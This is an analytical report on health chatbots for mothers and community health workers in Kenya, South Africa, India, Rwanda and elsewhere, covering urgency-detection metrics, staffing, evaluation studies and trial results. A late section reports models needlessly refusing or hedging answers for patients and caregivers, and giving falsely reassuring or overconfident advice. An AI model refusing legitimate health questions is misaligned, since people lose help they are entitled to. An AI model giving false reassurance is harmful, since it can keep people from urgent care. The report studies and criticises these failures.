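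A chatbot that asks questions also has to interpret the answers in context. About 30% of the participants' texts in the Kenyan data had fewer than ten characters. In one exchange a nurse asked whether a woman still had a headache, and she replied "yeah", which can only be recognised as urgent if it is read with the question. When Ngao and colleagues gave their model the nurse's previous message along with each text, it found 38% of urgent messages instead of 34%. Further training on similar pairs raised this to 45%. These results are poor and the model is old, but a newer model would also need the earlier message.

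Each question takes time, and a woman who feels faint may not answer. The software should therefore ask only one or two questions, skip them if the first message already describes a danger sign, and pass the case to staff if she does not answer within a few minutes.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a system detects urgent messages. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent messages that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly urgent.

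Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 50 of them are urgent, and sensitivity and specificity are both 85%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Not urgent | 142 | 808 | 950 |
| Total | 184 | 816 | 1,000 |

The system catches 85% of the 50 urgent messages, or about 42, and misses about 8. It also raises false alarms on 15% of the 950 non-urgent messages, or about 142, so only 42 of its 184 alarms (23%) are real. Most alarms are false because non-urgent messages far outnumber urgent ones. If 21.4% of the 1,000 messages were urgent, as in the Kenyan data, the same system would raise 182 real alarms and 118 false ones, and it would miss 32 urgent messages.

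An operator can reduce missed emergencies by lowering the score at which the system raises an alarm, but this also produces more false alarms. The next table shows the same system at four settings. It assumes that the scores of urgent and non-urgent messages each follow a bell curve, and that a nurse needs three minutes per alarm.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Nurse time |
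|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 1 | 475 | 9% | 26 hours |
| 94% | 70% | 3 | 285 | 14% | 17 hours |
| 85% | 85% | 8 | 142 | 23% | 9 hours |
| 70% | 94% | 15 | 57 | 38% | 5 hours |

Raising sensitivity from 85% to 94% catches five more emergencies for about seven more hours of work, or about an hour and a half each. That seems well worth the extra work. Raising it further to 98% catches only two more and takes almost ten more hours. Without more staff, either change would make the queue longer.

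The right setting for flagging urgent messages depends on what happens to the messages that aren't flagged. If staff will eventually read everything, the system only sets the reading order, and Ngao and colleagues wanted 95% of its alarms to be real. They set a different standard for systems whose unflagged messages nobody will read, which had to catch 95% of urgent messages (their sensitivity) while sparing nurses from reading at least 30% of all messages. Their best model met neither standard, and only half its alarms were real. A chatbot that answers unflagged messages automatically falls under the second case, so a ministry should judge it mainly by its sensitivity.

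### MomConnect's figures

Reach Digital Health reports that AAQ detects urgency with 85% accuracy and that about 100,000 urgent queries had needed human attention by May 2025. It concludes that the software identifies urgent cases quickly. That may be true, but the published figures can't show how many urgent cases the software misses.

Accuracy is the share of all messages, urgent or not, that the system sorts correctly. If 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent, a system that never raises an alarm has 95% accuracy. A system with 85% accuracy makes 150 errors. These could all be false alarms, or they could be 100 false alarms and 50 missed emergencies, which is all of them. MomConnect's software is surely not that bad, but its 85% accuracy doesn't show how many emergencies it misses.

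The 100,000 urgent queries don't show how well the software recognises emergencies either. They make up 11% of the 880,000 questions that Reach counts, or about 17% if its lower total is right. If they are messages that the software flagged, most could be false alarms, as in the example above, where it flags 18%. If they are cases that staff confirmed as urgent, the count excludes false alarms, but it also excludes any emergency that the software never passed on.

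Zhao and Samey recognised part of this problem. Because most of their test messages were non-urgent, they also reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. AUC is useful for comparing models, but it covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give the number of urgent messages missed at the threshold a service uses.

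To estimate that number, nurses have to read some of the messages the system did not flag. In the example, 8 of the 816 unflagged messages are urgent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten urgent messages. At 20 seconds per message, reading the sample would take less than six hours. The estimate would be rough, but MomConnect could repeat it every month and for each language, and publish the result next to its accuracy.

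### The PROMPTS helpdesk

In the version of PROMPTS that Zhang and colleagues tested, the software replied automatically when it was more than 75% confident of a message's topic. For each topic, clinicians had vetted one reply for pregnant women and another for those who had given birth. A pregnant woman who asked about a headache therefore got the standard text on headaches in pregnancy, whatever else she had mentioned.

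The software then asked whether this had answered her question. If she replied "Yes", it closed the case. If she replied "No", wrote anything else or didn't respond, it alerted the helpdesk to follow up. Treating silence as a "No" is a good rule, because the helpdesk will still follow up with a woman who has become too ill to type. But if the reply wrongly reassures a woman, she will answer "Yes" and the helpdesk won't be alerted.

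Over two weeks, the team randomly assigned 5,323 messages to the new model or the one it replaced, and compared how often women answered "Yes". The new model did better, with the largest gain on jaundice in newborns. But this test has the same weakness, because it shows only that women were more satisfied with the replies, and a mother can't tell whether a reassuring text about her baby's jaundice is correct. The comparison with labels from helpdesk staff is better evidence. When the new model classified a message as being about bleeding, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the old one. A senior official estimated that the automatic replies had cut the helpdesk's workload by about 12%.

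The software doesn't answer roughly 14% of messages, and these go to helpdesk staff, who are available around the clock. The staff promise to answer high-priority cases within a minute, but only if the software has recognised them as high-priority. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports a trial that found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs.

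At the current 15,000 questions a day, 14% would be 2,100. If each takes four minutes, that is 140 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about six people around the clock. Keeping one post filled at all times takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. PROMPTS would need around 30 people for the helpdesk, before allowing for busy hours. That is a substantial payroll, but much smaller than the one needed to answer everything by hand. In the pilot that supplied some of Ngao and colleagues' data, two nurses looked after 800 women. At that ratio, the 700,000 people who use PROMPTS each year would need 1,750 nurses.

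### ASHABot's nurses

ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for India's community health workers (ASHAs), brings in staff when it finds no clear answer in its roughly 40 source documents, which come from the Indian government, UNICEF and others. It forwards the question to a small group of nurses, and a model combines their replies into one, which reaches the health worker within hours, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers*. The non-profit Khushi Baby built ASHABot with technology from Microsoft Research and runs it in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. By the time of Microsoft's account, 869 ASHAs had joined and the system had carried more than 24,000 messages.

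Several nurses are more likely than one to notice a mistake, and a few hours is a reasonable wait for a question about contraception. Merging their replies is riskier because a summary might hide a disagreement. If two nurses say that a woman can wait and the third says that she should go to hospital, the ASHA should at least see that they disagreed, since that is the most important thing she could learn.

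The bigger problem is that a question can involve an emergency even when the chatbot's documents answer it. Microsoft's main example is an ASHA who asked about the ideal weight for a baby who wasn't gaining weight. The chatbot gave her a normal range, and when she asked what to do, it recommended feeding the baby eight to ten times a day. The documents evidently covered the question, so the chatbot didn't send it to a nurse. But a baby who doesn't gain weight may have an infection or a heart defect, and Microsoft doesn't mention a referral. ASHAs have only 23 days of basic training, so a tool for them also needs to detect urgent cases.

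### Nights, weekends and queues

Before AAQ, MomConnect's helpdesk was too slow for emergencies even when it was staffed. The PyCon DE conference talk *Ask-A-Question* describes a pregnant woman who could not feel her baby move and waited hours for a reply. Each operator had hundreds of messages to answer a day.

Urgency detection shortens the wait for a reply only if staff are available to respond to flagged messages. If a helpdesk works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, a message sent at 5 p.m. on Monday waits 15 hours, and one sent just after closing on Friday waits 64. The nurse who arrives on Monday may find 100 flagged messages, which take her five hours to read at three minutes each. If she reads them in order of arrival, a real emergency waits another two and a half hours on average. Sorting them by urgency score adds no work for her and puts most of the real emergencies near the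 top.

Whether a nurse can cover the night from home depends on the number of messages. If a fifth of them arrive at night, a service with 1,000 messages a day would still raise about 18 alarms a night at the strictest setting in the table above. That is too many for a nurse on call at home, so the service would need a staffed night shift. A service with 100 messages a day would raise about two, which one nurse on call could handle. Small services could also share a night desk or pass their alarms to a hospital that is already open at night, provided the hospital has agreed and someone there has the phone that receives them.

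When nobody is on duty, the software should immediately send an approved reply to every flagged message. The reply has to say that no one will read the message before morning, because a woman who expects an answer may stay at home to wait for it. It shouldn't send everyone to hospital, since about three in four alarms are false and some of these women would have to walk for hours in the dark. The reply might say: "Nobody can read your message before 8 a.m. If you are bleeding, have a bad headache or can't feel your baby move, go to a hospital now." It should also give the number of an emergency line, if one works at night. In the morning, a nurse should phone the women with the highest scores instead of waiting for them to write again.

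### When the nearest clinic can't help

Even a prompt and correct instruction to go to the nearest clinic can waste hours, because the clinic may be closed or unable to do a caesarean or give blood. *Leveraging private sector partnerships to sustainably connect high-risk mothers to emergency transport* (Waita and Bwire, 2024) reports that facilities in Kenya's Kakamega County "bounced-around" mothers who needed a higher level of care. A 2019 assessment attributed this to a lack of data for sending ambulances to the right place, a lack of basic equipment and trained staff, and the absence of a lasting source of money.

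Jacaranda responded by connecting PROMPTS to Rescue.co's ambulance dispatch service. Over ten months, this got 1,371 women to care, and response times fell by 90%. Waita and Bwire, who report these figures, work for Jacaranda. The percentage also doesn't show how long women still waited. *Leveraging innovative technology and health data to enhance access to emergency care* gives Rescue.co's average response time in rural counties as under 30 minutes, compared with hours or days before. That figure comes from the company's own dispatch records, and nobody has yet measured how the faster ambulances affected patients.

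Other places have organised transport without a chatbot. *Strengthening Kampala's Urban Referral System for Maternal and Newborn Care* (Ononge, Magunda and colleagues, 2023) describes an emergency call centre that sends ambulances to mothers and newborns and tracks them with a smartphone app. In Homa Bay, a rural Kenyan county where many mothers die, the MAccess project combined text conversations with a health worker and a 24-hour ride-hailing service. Community health workers signed women up during regular home visits. *Narratives of Women Using a 24-Hour Ride-Hailing Transport System* reports interviews with users, which can show how women experienced the service but not whether it saved lives. Still, a car may be easier for a poor district to arrange than an ambulance, and it is enough for a woman who can sit up and needs no treatment on the way.

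A helpdesk without any of this can still keep a list of which facilities do caesareans, store blood and open at night, with a phone number for each. The nurse can then call before sending a woman on a long journey, and choose a hospital further away if the nearest has no surgeon that night. The nurse should also phone the woman a few hours later, because otherwise the helpdesk will record a successful referral for someone who found the facility closed and went home.

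## Whether the answers are right and whether people can use them

Most of the studies described so far measure whether experts approve of a chatbot's answers, which doesn't show whether people make better decisions after reading them. Suppose the woman with the headache and the swollen face gets a reply that lists four possible causes, names pre-eclampsia third, and suggests seeing a health worker "if concerned". A doctor might give the reply four out of five because nothing in it is false, but the woman might still decide that she has been sleeping badly and stay at home.

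### The Rwandan test

The fullest test of answers for community health workers was done in Rwanda and is reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 community health workers from four districts described typical cases and asked a question about each, recording 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses checked the recordings for missing information, poor sound and departures from a set format, and rejected 1,534, which left 5,609. Linguists then corrected the machine-generated transcripts and translations.

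Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers, and so did five models. Six senior doctors graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- knowledge
- reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omissions
- how severe any harm could be
- how likely harm is
- clarity
- fit with conditions in Rwanda
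- demographic bias

A higher score is better on all of them. The doctors graded in pairs and discussed any scores more than a point apart. The team dropped 18 questions on which a pair could not agree, leaving 506.

| Who answered | Average score in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | about 3.7 |

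All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every measure. Meditron, the only one built for medicine, scored lowest of the five. Gemini's lead over the general practitioners ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 points across the measures. The practitioners did well at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but badly on omissions (3.38), because they wrote short answers. Health workers may still prefer short answers while treating a patient, since they have less time to read than a grader does.

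The doctors graded 108 of the 524 questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable, and the other four models lost an average of 0.15 points but still scored higher than the clinicians. That is a small loss, but the models avoided most of the problems that speech causes because linguists had already corrected the transcripts, which nobody does in a live voice service.

A model's answer cost an average of 0.35 cents in English and 0.44 cents in Kinyarwanda, which needs more tokens. The team paid nurses $3.80 and general practitioners $5.43 per answer, probably more than a health service would. Grading cost $9.17 per assessment, over 2,000 times as much as a model's answer. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that fee.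 A ministry could instead check a random sample of 1,000 answers a month, which would cost about $110,000 a year at the full fee.

### What written questions leave out

The health workers had a day of training in how to describe a case and were instructed to include the patient's age, sex and illness. Nurses then removed about a fifth of the questions. The models therefore received complete descriptions, which a frightened mother rarely provides. In Nepal, where members of the public typed their own questions, specialists rated only about a third of the answers as proper, although that chatbot used a much older model.

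Each Rwandan test also stopped after one question and one answer. This left no room for further questions, such as whether the child was drinking, and nobody acted on the answers. PATH's follow-up study uses recordings of real consultations and should be a harder test.

An average score can also hide a few dangerous answers. If 98 out of 100 answers score 4.6 and the other two score 1 because they could kill someone, the average is still 4.53. To judge safety, a ministry needs to know how many answers scored at the bottom of the scale.

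### Health workers with and without ChatGPT

In the Nigerian study, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, health workers, not patients, used the model. In March 2024, 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos answered 15 questions that women had asked at an outreach event, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians graded the 1,080 answers from 1 to 5 without being told which had been written with ChatGPT.

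ChatGPT raised the median scores for completeness and empathy from 3 to 4. The medians for accuracy and safety stayed at 4, though the ratings as a whole rose somewhat. Scores rose most for community health extension workers and nurses. Eight women who were not clinicians compared pairs of answers. They trusted the ChatGPT-aided answer more in 60% of comparisons, and in 70% when a community health extension worker had written both.

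The study's design probably exaggerates the benefit of ChatGPT. Everyone used ChatGPT on their second attempt, after they had already thought about each question. The aided answers were also longer, at about 120 words instead of 75, so the graders could often have guessed which they were reading. If each clinician graded every answer, they had to grade 216 a day to finish in the five days allowed.

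Length also matters to readers. A reading-level formula rated the aided answers as requiring more than 13 years of schooling. The eight women still found them easier to understand, but six of the women had university degrees. A mother who left school at 12 might not find them easier. By text message, the longer answer would take five parts instead of three.

The graders agreed least about safety. The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

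kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Kappa for safety was 0.50 with ChatGPT and 0.44 without, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for overall preference. The clinicians largely agreed on which answers they preferred but agreed much less on which were safe. If a ministry relies on one doctor's safety ratings, the results will partly reflect how cautious that doctor is.

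### Scales, checklists and model judges

Experts rated answers on scales in the Rwandan and Nigerian studies, and doctors did the same for HelpMum's models. Scales work for any question, but fluent, thorough writing scores higher, and one grader may give a 4 where another would give a 3.

Checklists are stricter. Doctors list in advance what a good answer to a particular question must contain and assign points to each item, with negative points for dangerous advice. The table shows an invented checklist applied to a reply to the woman with the swollen face.

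| Item | Points available | Points the reply gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to a health facility today | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that someone must measure her blood pressure | 5 | 5 |
| Names pre-eclampsia | 3 | 3 |
| Uses plain words | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −8 | −8 |
| **Total** | 20 | 2 |

The reply scores 2 out of 20, or 10%, although it is clear and well informed and might do well on a rating scale. HealthBench, which Ren used for MAM-AI, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. The main drawback is that someone has to write a checklist for every question, and a reply loses no points for a mistake that the checklist's writers didn't foresee.

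The third method is to have a language model grade the answers. This costs almost nothing, but earlier tests gave reasons for caution. MATRI's judge at first marked down advice that followed Indian guidelines, and Ren's too often marked criteria as met when doctors considered them unmet.

### Where people and model judges disagreed

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with ordinary users in India. The researchers first asked five civil-society organisations what people want to know about health. Fifteen paid workers, all native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions from their own lives. One question was whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, and another was how to control diabetes without taking the tablets.

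The answers came from three models, Alibaba's Qwen3, Sarvam-M from India, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Twenty-three native speakers judged the answers, as did two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself. All the judges ranked Llama last. In direct comparisons, the native speakers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M higher. Sarvam-M rated Qwen3's answers above its own, so it showed no obvious bias towards itself.

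When rating answers one at a time, the model judges gave nearly all of them top marks, while people's ratings varied much more. The correlation between either model's scores and people's scores was about 0.13, so a model judge's scores account for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.40), so a ministry that used one model to check the other could easily become falsely confident in the ratings.

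This doesn't show that the human raters were right. They didn't have to be clinicians, and they rated accuracy by general impression. Someone who dislikes diabetes tablets may welcome an answer full of diet tips, while a doctor would want a warning about stopping treatment. Also, a judge that gives almost everything top marks can't correlate strongly with any other judge. Community judges are well placed to assess whether an answer is clear and practical, but a ministry still needs clinicians to check whether it is correct.

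*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar split. Five physicians rated ChatGPT clearly better than two other models on accuracy and potential harm, while ten lay people rated all three about equally well. The lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The panels were small and the lay people were mostly young, educated Europeans, but completeness and clarity probably conflict more for readers with less schooling.

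### Graders who have met the patient

Even expert graders can be misled if they see only written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health extension worker saw each patient, drafted a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. Academic doctors graded some of the plans from the written notes alone.

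The academic doctors rated the revised plans higher, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. Laboratory tests supported the physicians' assessment. The feedback removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary ones for urinary infections and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

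The most natural explanation is that a model can make a note more consistent without making it more accurate. If the health worker misses a symptom, it won't be in the note for the model or a grader to use. But missed symptoms explain only part of the result. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The Rwandan graders also saw only text, so their high scores are best read as an upper limit on how useful the answers would be at a bedside.

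### What happened when people used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people can use the answers in a study of 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

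Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. One group talked to GPT-4o, one to Llama 3 and one to Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
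| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did as well as the people with a model at choosing what to do, and better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model named a condition, about 47% of the control group did.

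Information was lost in both directions of the conversations. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own and in 69% when talking to people, a drop of 26 points. People's final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the first message left out important details, and only seven of those people added any later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from the answer. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

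People also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions.

A cheaper test with simulated patients would have missed most of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and its results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Scores on medical exam questions predicted real people's results just as poorly. A ministry that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could wrongly conclude that it works.

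Bean's team concludes on its website that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is fair for naming conditions but too strong for deciding what to do, where the chatbot and control groups didn't differ. Deciding what to do matters more, since a woman who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what she has.

The participants were also healthy people imagining an illness, who had good internet access and a national health service. They used general models that nobody had set up to ask questions or to start their answers with an instruction. A service built to do both might work much better, but its operator would have to show that with real users.

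### Which findings will age

All the models in the Rwandan, Lagos and British studies are out of date. According to OpenAI figures reported in ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*, the rate of invented content in medical answers is 1.6% for GPT-5 and 15.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was one of the best models in the Rwandan test, and Bean and colleagues also used it. The rankings in both studies are therefore of little use now, as are the exact prices. The small loss in Kinyarwanda has probably shrunk. But newer models can't improve much on the Rwandan scores, because 4.56 out of 5 leaves little room.

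Communication problems between people and chatbots may last longer, because people will still leave out symptoms they don't know are important. A better model can make up for some of this by asking about symptoms, and AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) argues that chatbots must become much better at drawing out such details. Whether people can use the reply depends more on how it is written. "Go to the hospital now" is harder to misuse than a list of three conditions, and a ministry can change the wording of replies without waiting for a better model.

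*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different test conditions, for 960 responses in all. The service's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

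*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the design of such a test affects how badly a model seems to do. This is plausible, because a model that has to pick one category from a list can't add "but go at once if you start vomiting", as it might in a normal conversation. But the "not only" in the title implies that some of the failures are real. Neither study involved patients, so neither can show how people would have acted.

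There is little evidence on users outside rich countries. In China, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a randomised trial with 2,113 people from urban and rural areas in 11 provinces. All of them had a consultation, and half first prepared for it using a chatbot with built-in lessons. The prepared group scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, compared with 2.34 for the other group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This is encouraging because it shows that people can learn from such a service. But the comparison group got no preparation, so ordinary lessons might have worked as well, and knowing more doesn't guarantee a better decision.

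*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a closer match to the British study. The trial compared people using a model with people using a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be out yet. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a large trial in Kenyan clinics, found that a model's help for health workers was safe but did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

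### False reassurance, overconfidence and refusals

False reassurance is especially dangerous because people already tend to underestimate how serious their symptoms are. In the British study, all four groups did this, including the one that didn't use a model. A chatbot can therefore do harm just by sounding calm, if its tone confirms the user's hope that the problem is minor.

Models' answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, and some users take that confidence as a sign that an answer is right. One of Bean's participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Health workers can make the same mistake. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes earlier research in which India's ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible and misread even simple graphics meant to explain it. In Lagos, community health extension workers reported disagreeing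 with ChatGPT less than doctors and nurses did. In Kano, the health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones.

Ministries often describe health workers as the safeguard against a model's errors. These results suggest that the workers with the least training are the weakest safeguard, and they are also the ones the tools could help most. Telling people to be sceptical may not be enough, since the Kano health workers had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly wrong.

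Excessive caution does harm too. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, presented as coming from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, but gave caregivers and patients simplified advice full of hedges. "Please speak to a mental health professional" may be reasonable advice in London, but it doesn't help a depressed woman in a district with no psychiatrist. A teenager whose question about contraception is refused may not ask anyone else.

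Most grading methods miss the harm from needless refusals, because a refusal contains no false statements and so can score perfectly on accuracy and on potential harm. Grading with a checklist catches it, because a reply that says nothing useful earns no points. A ministry should therefore count needless refusals separately and treat them as errors. Refusing to discuss possible causes is still right in an emergency, as long as the reply tells the person where to go.

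### A good doctor or no advice

Much of the disagreement about these chatbots is over what they should be compared with. One side says that a medical service has to meet medical standards. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) applies this view to systems that would sort patients with little or no clinician involvement. It accepts that models have the knowledge but argues from results like Bean's that they are still unfit for the job.

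The best argument for this standard is that people tend to trust an answer more when it comes from their government. A woman may ignore a stranger's advice online but trust a reply from the health ministry, so a wrong reply can keep her from care she would otherwise have sought. A chatbot can also harm more people than a bad doctor can, because it repeats the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about bleeding. And if "better than nothing" is good enough for poor countries, their governments have less reason to hire unemployed nurses.

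Those who oppose holding chatbots to a doctor's standard point out that a good doctor often isn't available. Many patients live hours from a clinic, and the diagnosis they get there is often wrong. The Rwandan clinicians, who had time to write and were paid well for each answer, still scored below every model. People are also already using AI for health information, and *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* notes that those who face barriers to health care are even more likely to do so. It argues for pursuing the benefits of AI wherever possible. On this view, a ministry that waits for a chatbot to meet a doctor's standard leaves people with general chatbots that lack information about local clinics, and nobody counts the deaths that the delayed service might have prevented.

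A rough calculation shows why the answer can differ from place to place. Suppose that 100 women with a danger sign write to the chatbot, and that it recognises the sign in 85% of them. Suppose also that half the women who would have stayed at home go to hospital if it tells them to, and that every woman it wrongly reassures stays at home.

| | Remote district | Town with a hospital |
|---|---|---|
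| Would have gone anyway | 20 | 80 |
| Would have stayed at home | 80 | 20 |
| Extra women who go | 80 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 34 | 20 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Women wrongly kept at home | 20 × 0.15 = 3 | 80 × 0.15 = 12 |
| Net effect | 31 more go | 3.5 fewer go |

Under these assumptions, the same chatbot helps in the remote district but does harm in the town. It does more good than harm only if fewer than about 74% of the women would have gone anyway. If it recognised 95% of cases, it would help in both places.

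The fair comparison for a launch decision is therefore with what people do now, which usually includes getting advice somewhere. Someone who can reach a chatbot on WhatsApp can usually also reach a search engine, and Bean's control group did at least as well using one. Women with a basic phone and no internet have fewer alternatives, so a text-message service has a lower standard to beat.

Before launching a chatbot, a ministry can test whether it helps people choose the right next step. The ministry could give people scenarios in their own language, let half use the chatbot and the rest use whatever they normally would, and ask everyone what they would do next. If 43% choose correctly without the chatbot, about 390 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 53% with it. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

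## What trials show about care and health

Someone who knows the right next step still has to take it, and there has to be good care at the end of it. Suppose 100 women with a danger sign write to a chatbot and 85 get a correct answer. Of these, 90% read it, 80% of the readers believe it, 60% of the believers set out, 70% of those reach a clinic that is open and equipped, and the staff treat 80% of the arrivals properly:

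100 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 21

With these invented percentages, only about 21 of the 100 women get good treatment. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% would increase that to 23, while getting 90% of the women who travel to a working clinic would increase it to 26. Better answers may therefore do little for health where clinics are weak. Some of the 21 would have gone to a clinic even without the chatbot, so a trial needs a comparison group to find out how many it helped.

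Most studies measure only one or two of these links.

| Link | Who has measured it |
|---|---|
| The answer is right | Many studies, including the Rwandan test |
| People use the service | The MATRI pilot, by counting messages |
| They draw the right conclusion | Bean and colleagues, with imagined illnesses |
| They act on it | *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, by asking them |
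| Health workers plan better care | Abaluck and colleagues, with a tool for health workers |
| Patients recover | *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with a tool for clinicians |

### The PROMPTS trial

The best evidence on a public service comes from the trial of PROMPTS in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties to offer PROMPTS or to carry on as usual. In November and December 2021 they recruited 6,139 pregnant women at these facilities. They phoned women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth.

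About 85% of the women at PROMPTS facilities reported getting the messages, compared with 9% at the other facilities. The trial's survey staff invited the women in person, so take-up may be lower when clinics enrol women themselves, as it was at first in Makueni.

The researchers grouped the outcomes into six areas and combined each group into one score. The table gives the effect on each score in standard deviations, with examples of what did and didn't change.

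| Area | Effect (95% interval) | Example of a change | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Score on danger signs in pregnancy: 67% to 71% | Danger signs after birth and in newborns |
| Preparing for birth | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Reached the facility less than two hours before the birth: 25% to 22% | Plan to breastfeed within an hour |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Made the recommended postnatal visits: 41% to 48% | Number of antenatal visits; birth in a facility |
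| Care for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for the mother after birth: 14% to 16% | Care for danger signs in pregnancy and in newborns |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Often talked or sang to the baby: 82% to 88% | Exclusive breastfeeding |
| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Provider examined the mother: 54% to 61% | Newborn vaccination; offer of cervical screening |

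These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations moves the average woman from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. But PROMPTS is cheap, at 74 cents per woman by Jacaranda's estimate. For every 100 women invited, about 76 more enrolled than would have otherwise, at a cost of $56, and about seven more made the recommended postnatal visits. That is roughly $8 for each additional woman who made the visits, which seems good value if the effect is real.

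Some outcomes had little room to improve because 98% of women in the comparison group gave birth in a health facility and 93% breastfed exclusively. IPA's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, a summary by the research organisation that helped to run the trial, lists breastfeeding among the practices that improved, but the trial found no significant difference in breastfeeding between the groups.

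### The danger-sign result

Care for danger signs is the most important area for an emergency like pre-eclampsia, and it is the only one of the six in which the trial found no significant effect. The result is inconclusive because the measure is hard to interpret. The researchers divided the number of women who had sought care for a danger sign by the number of all women interviewed, including those who had no danger sign.

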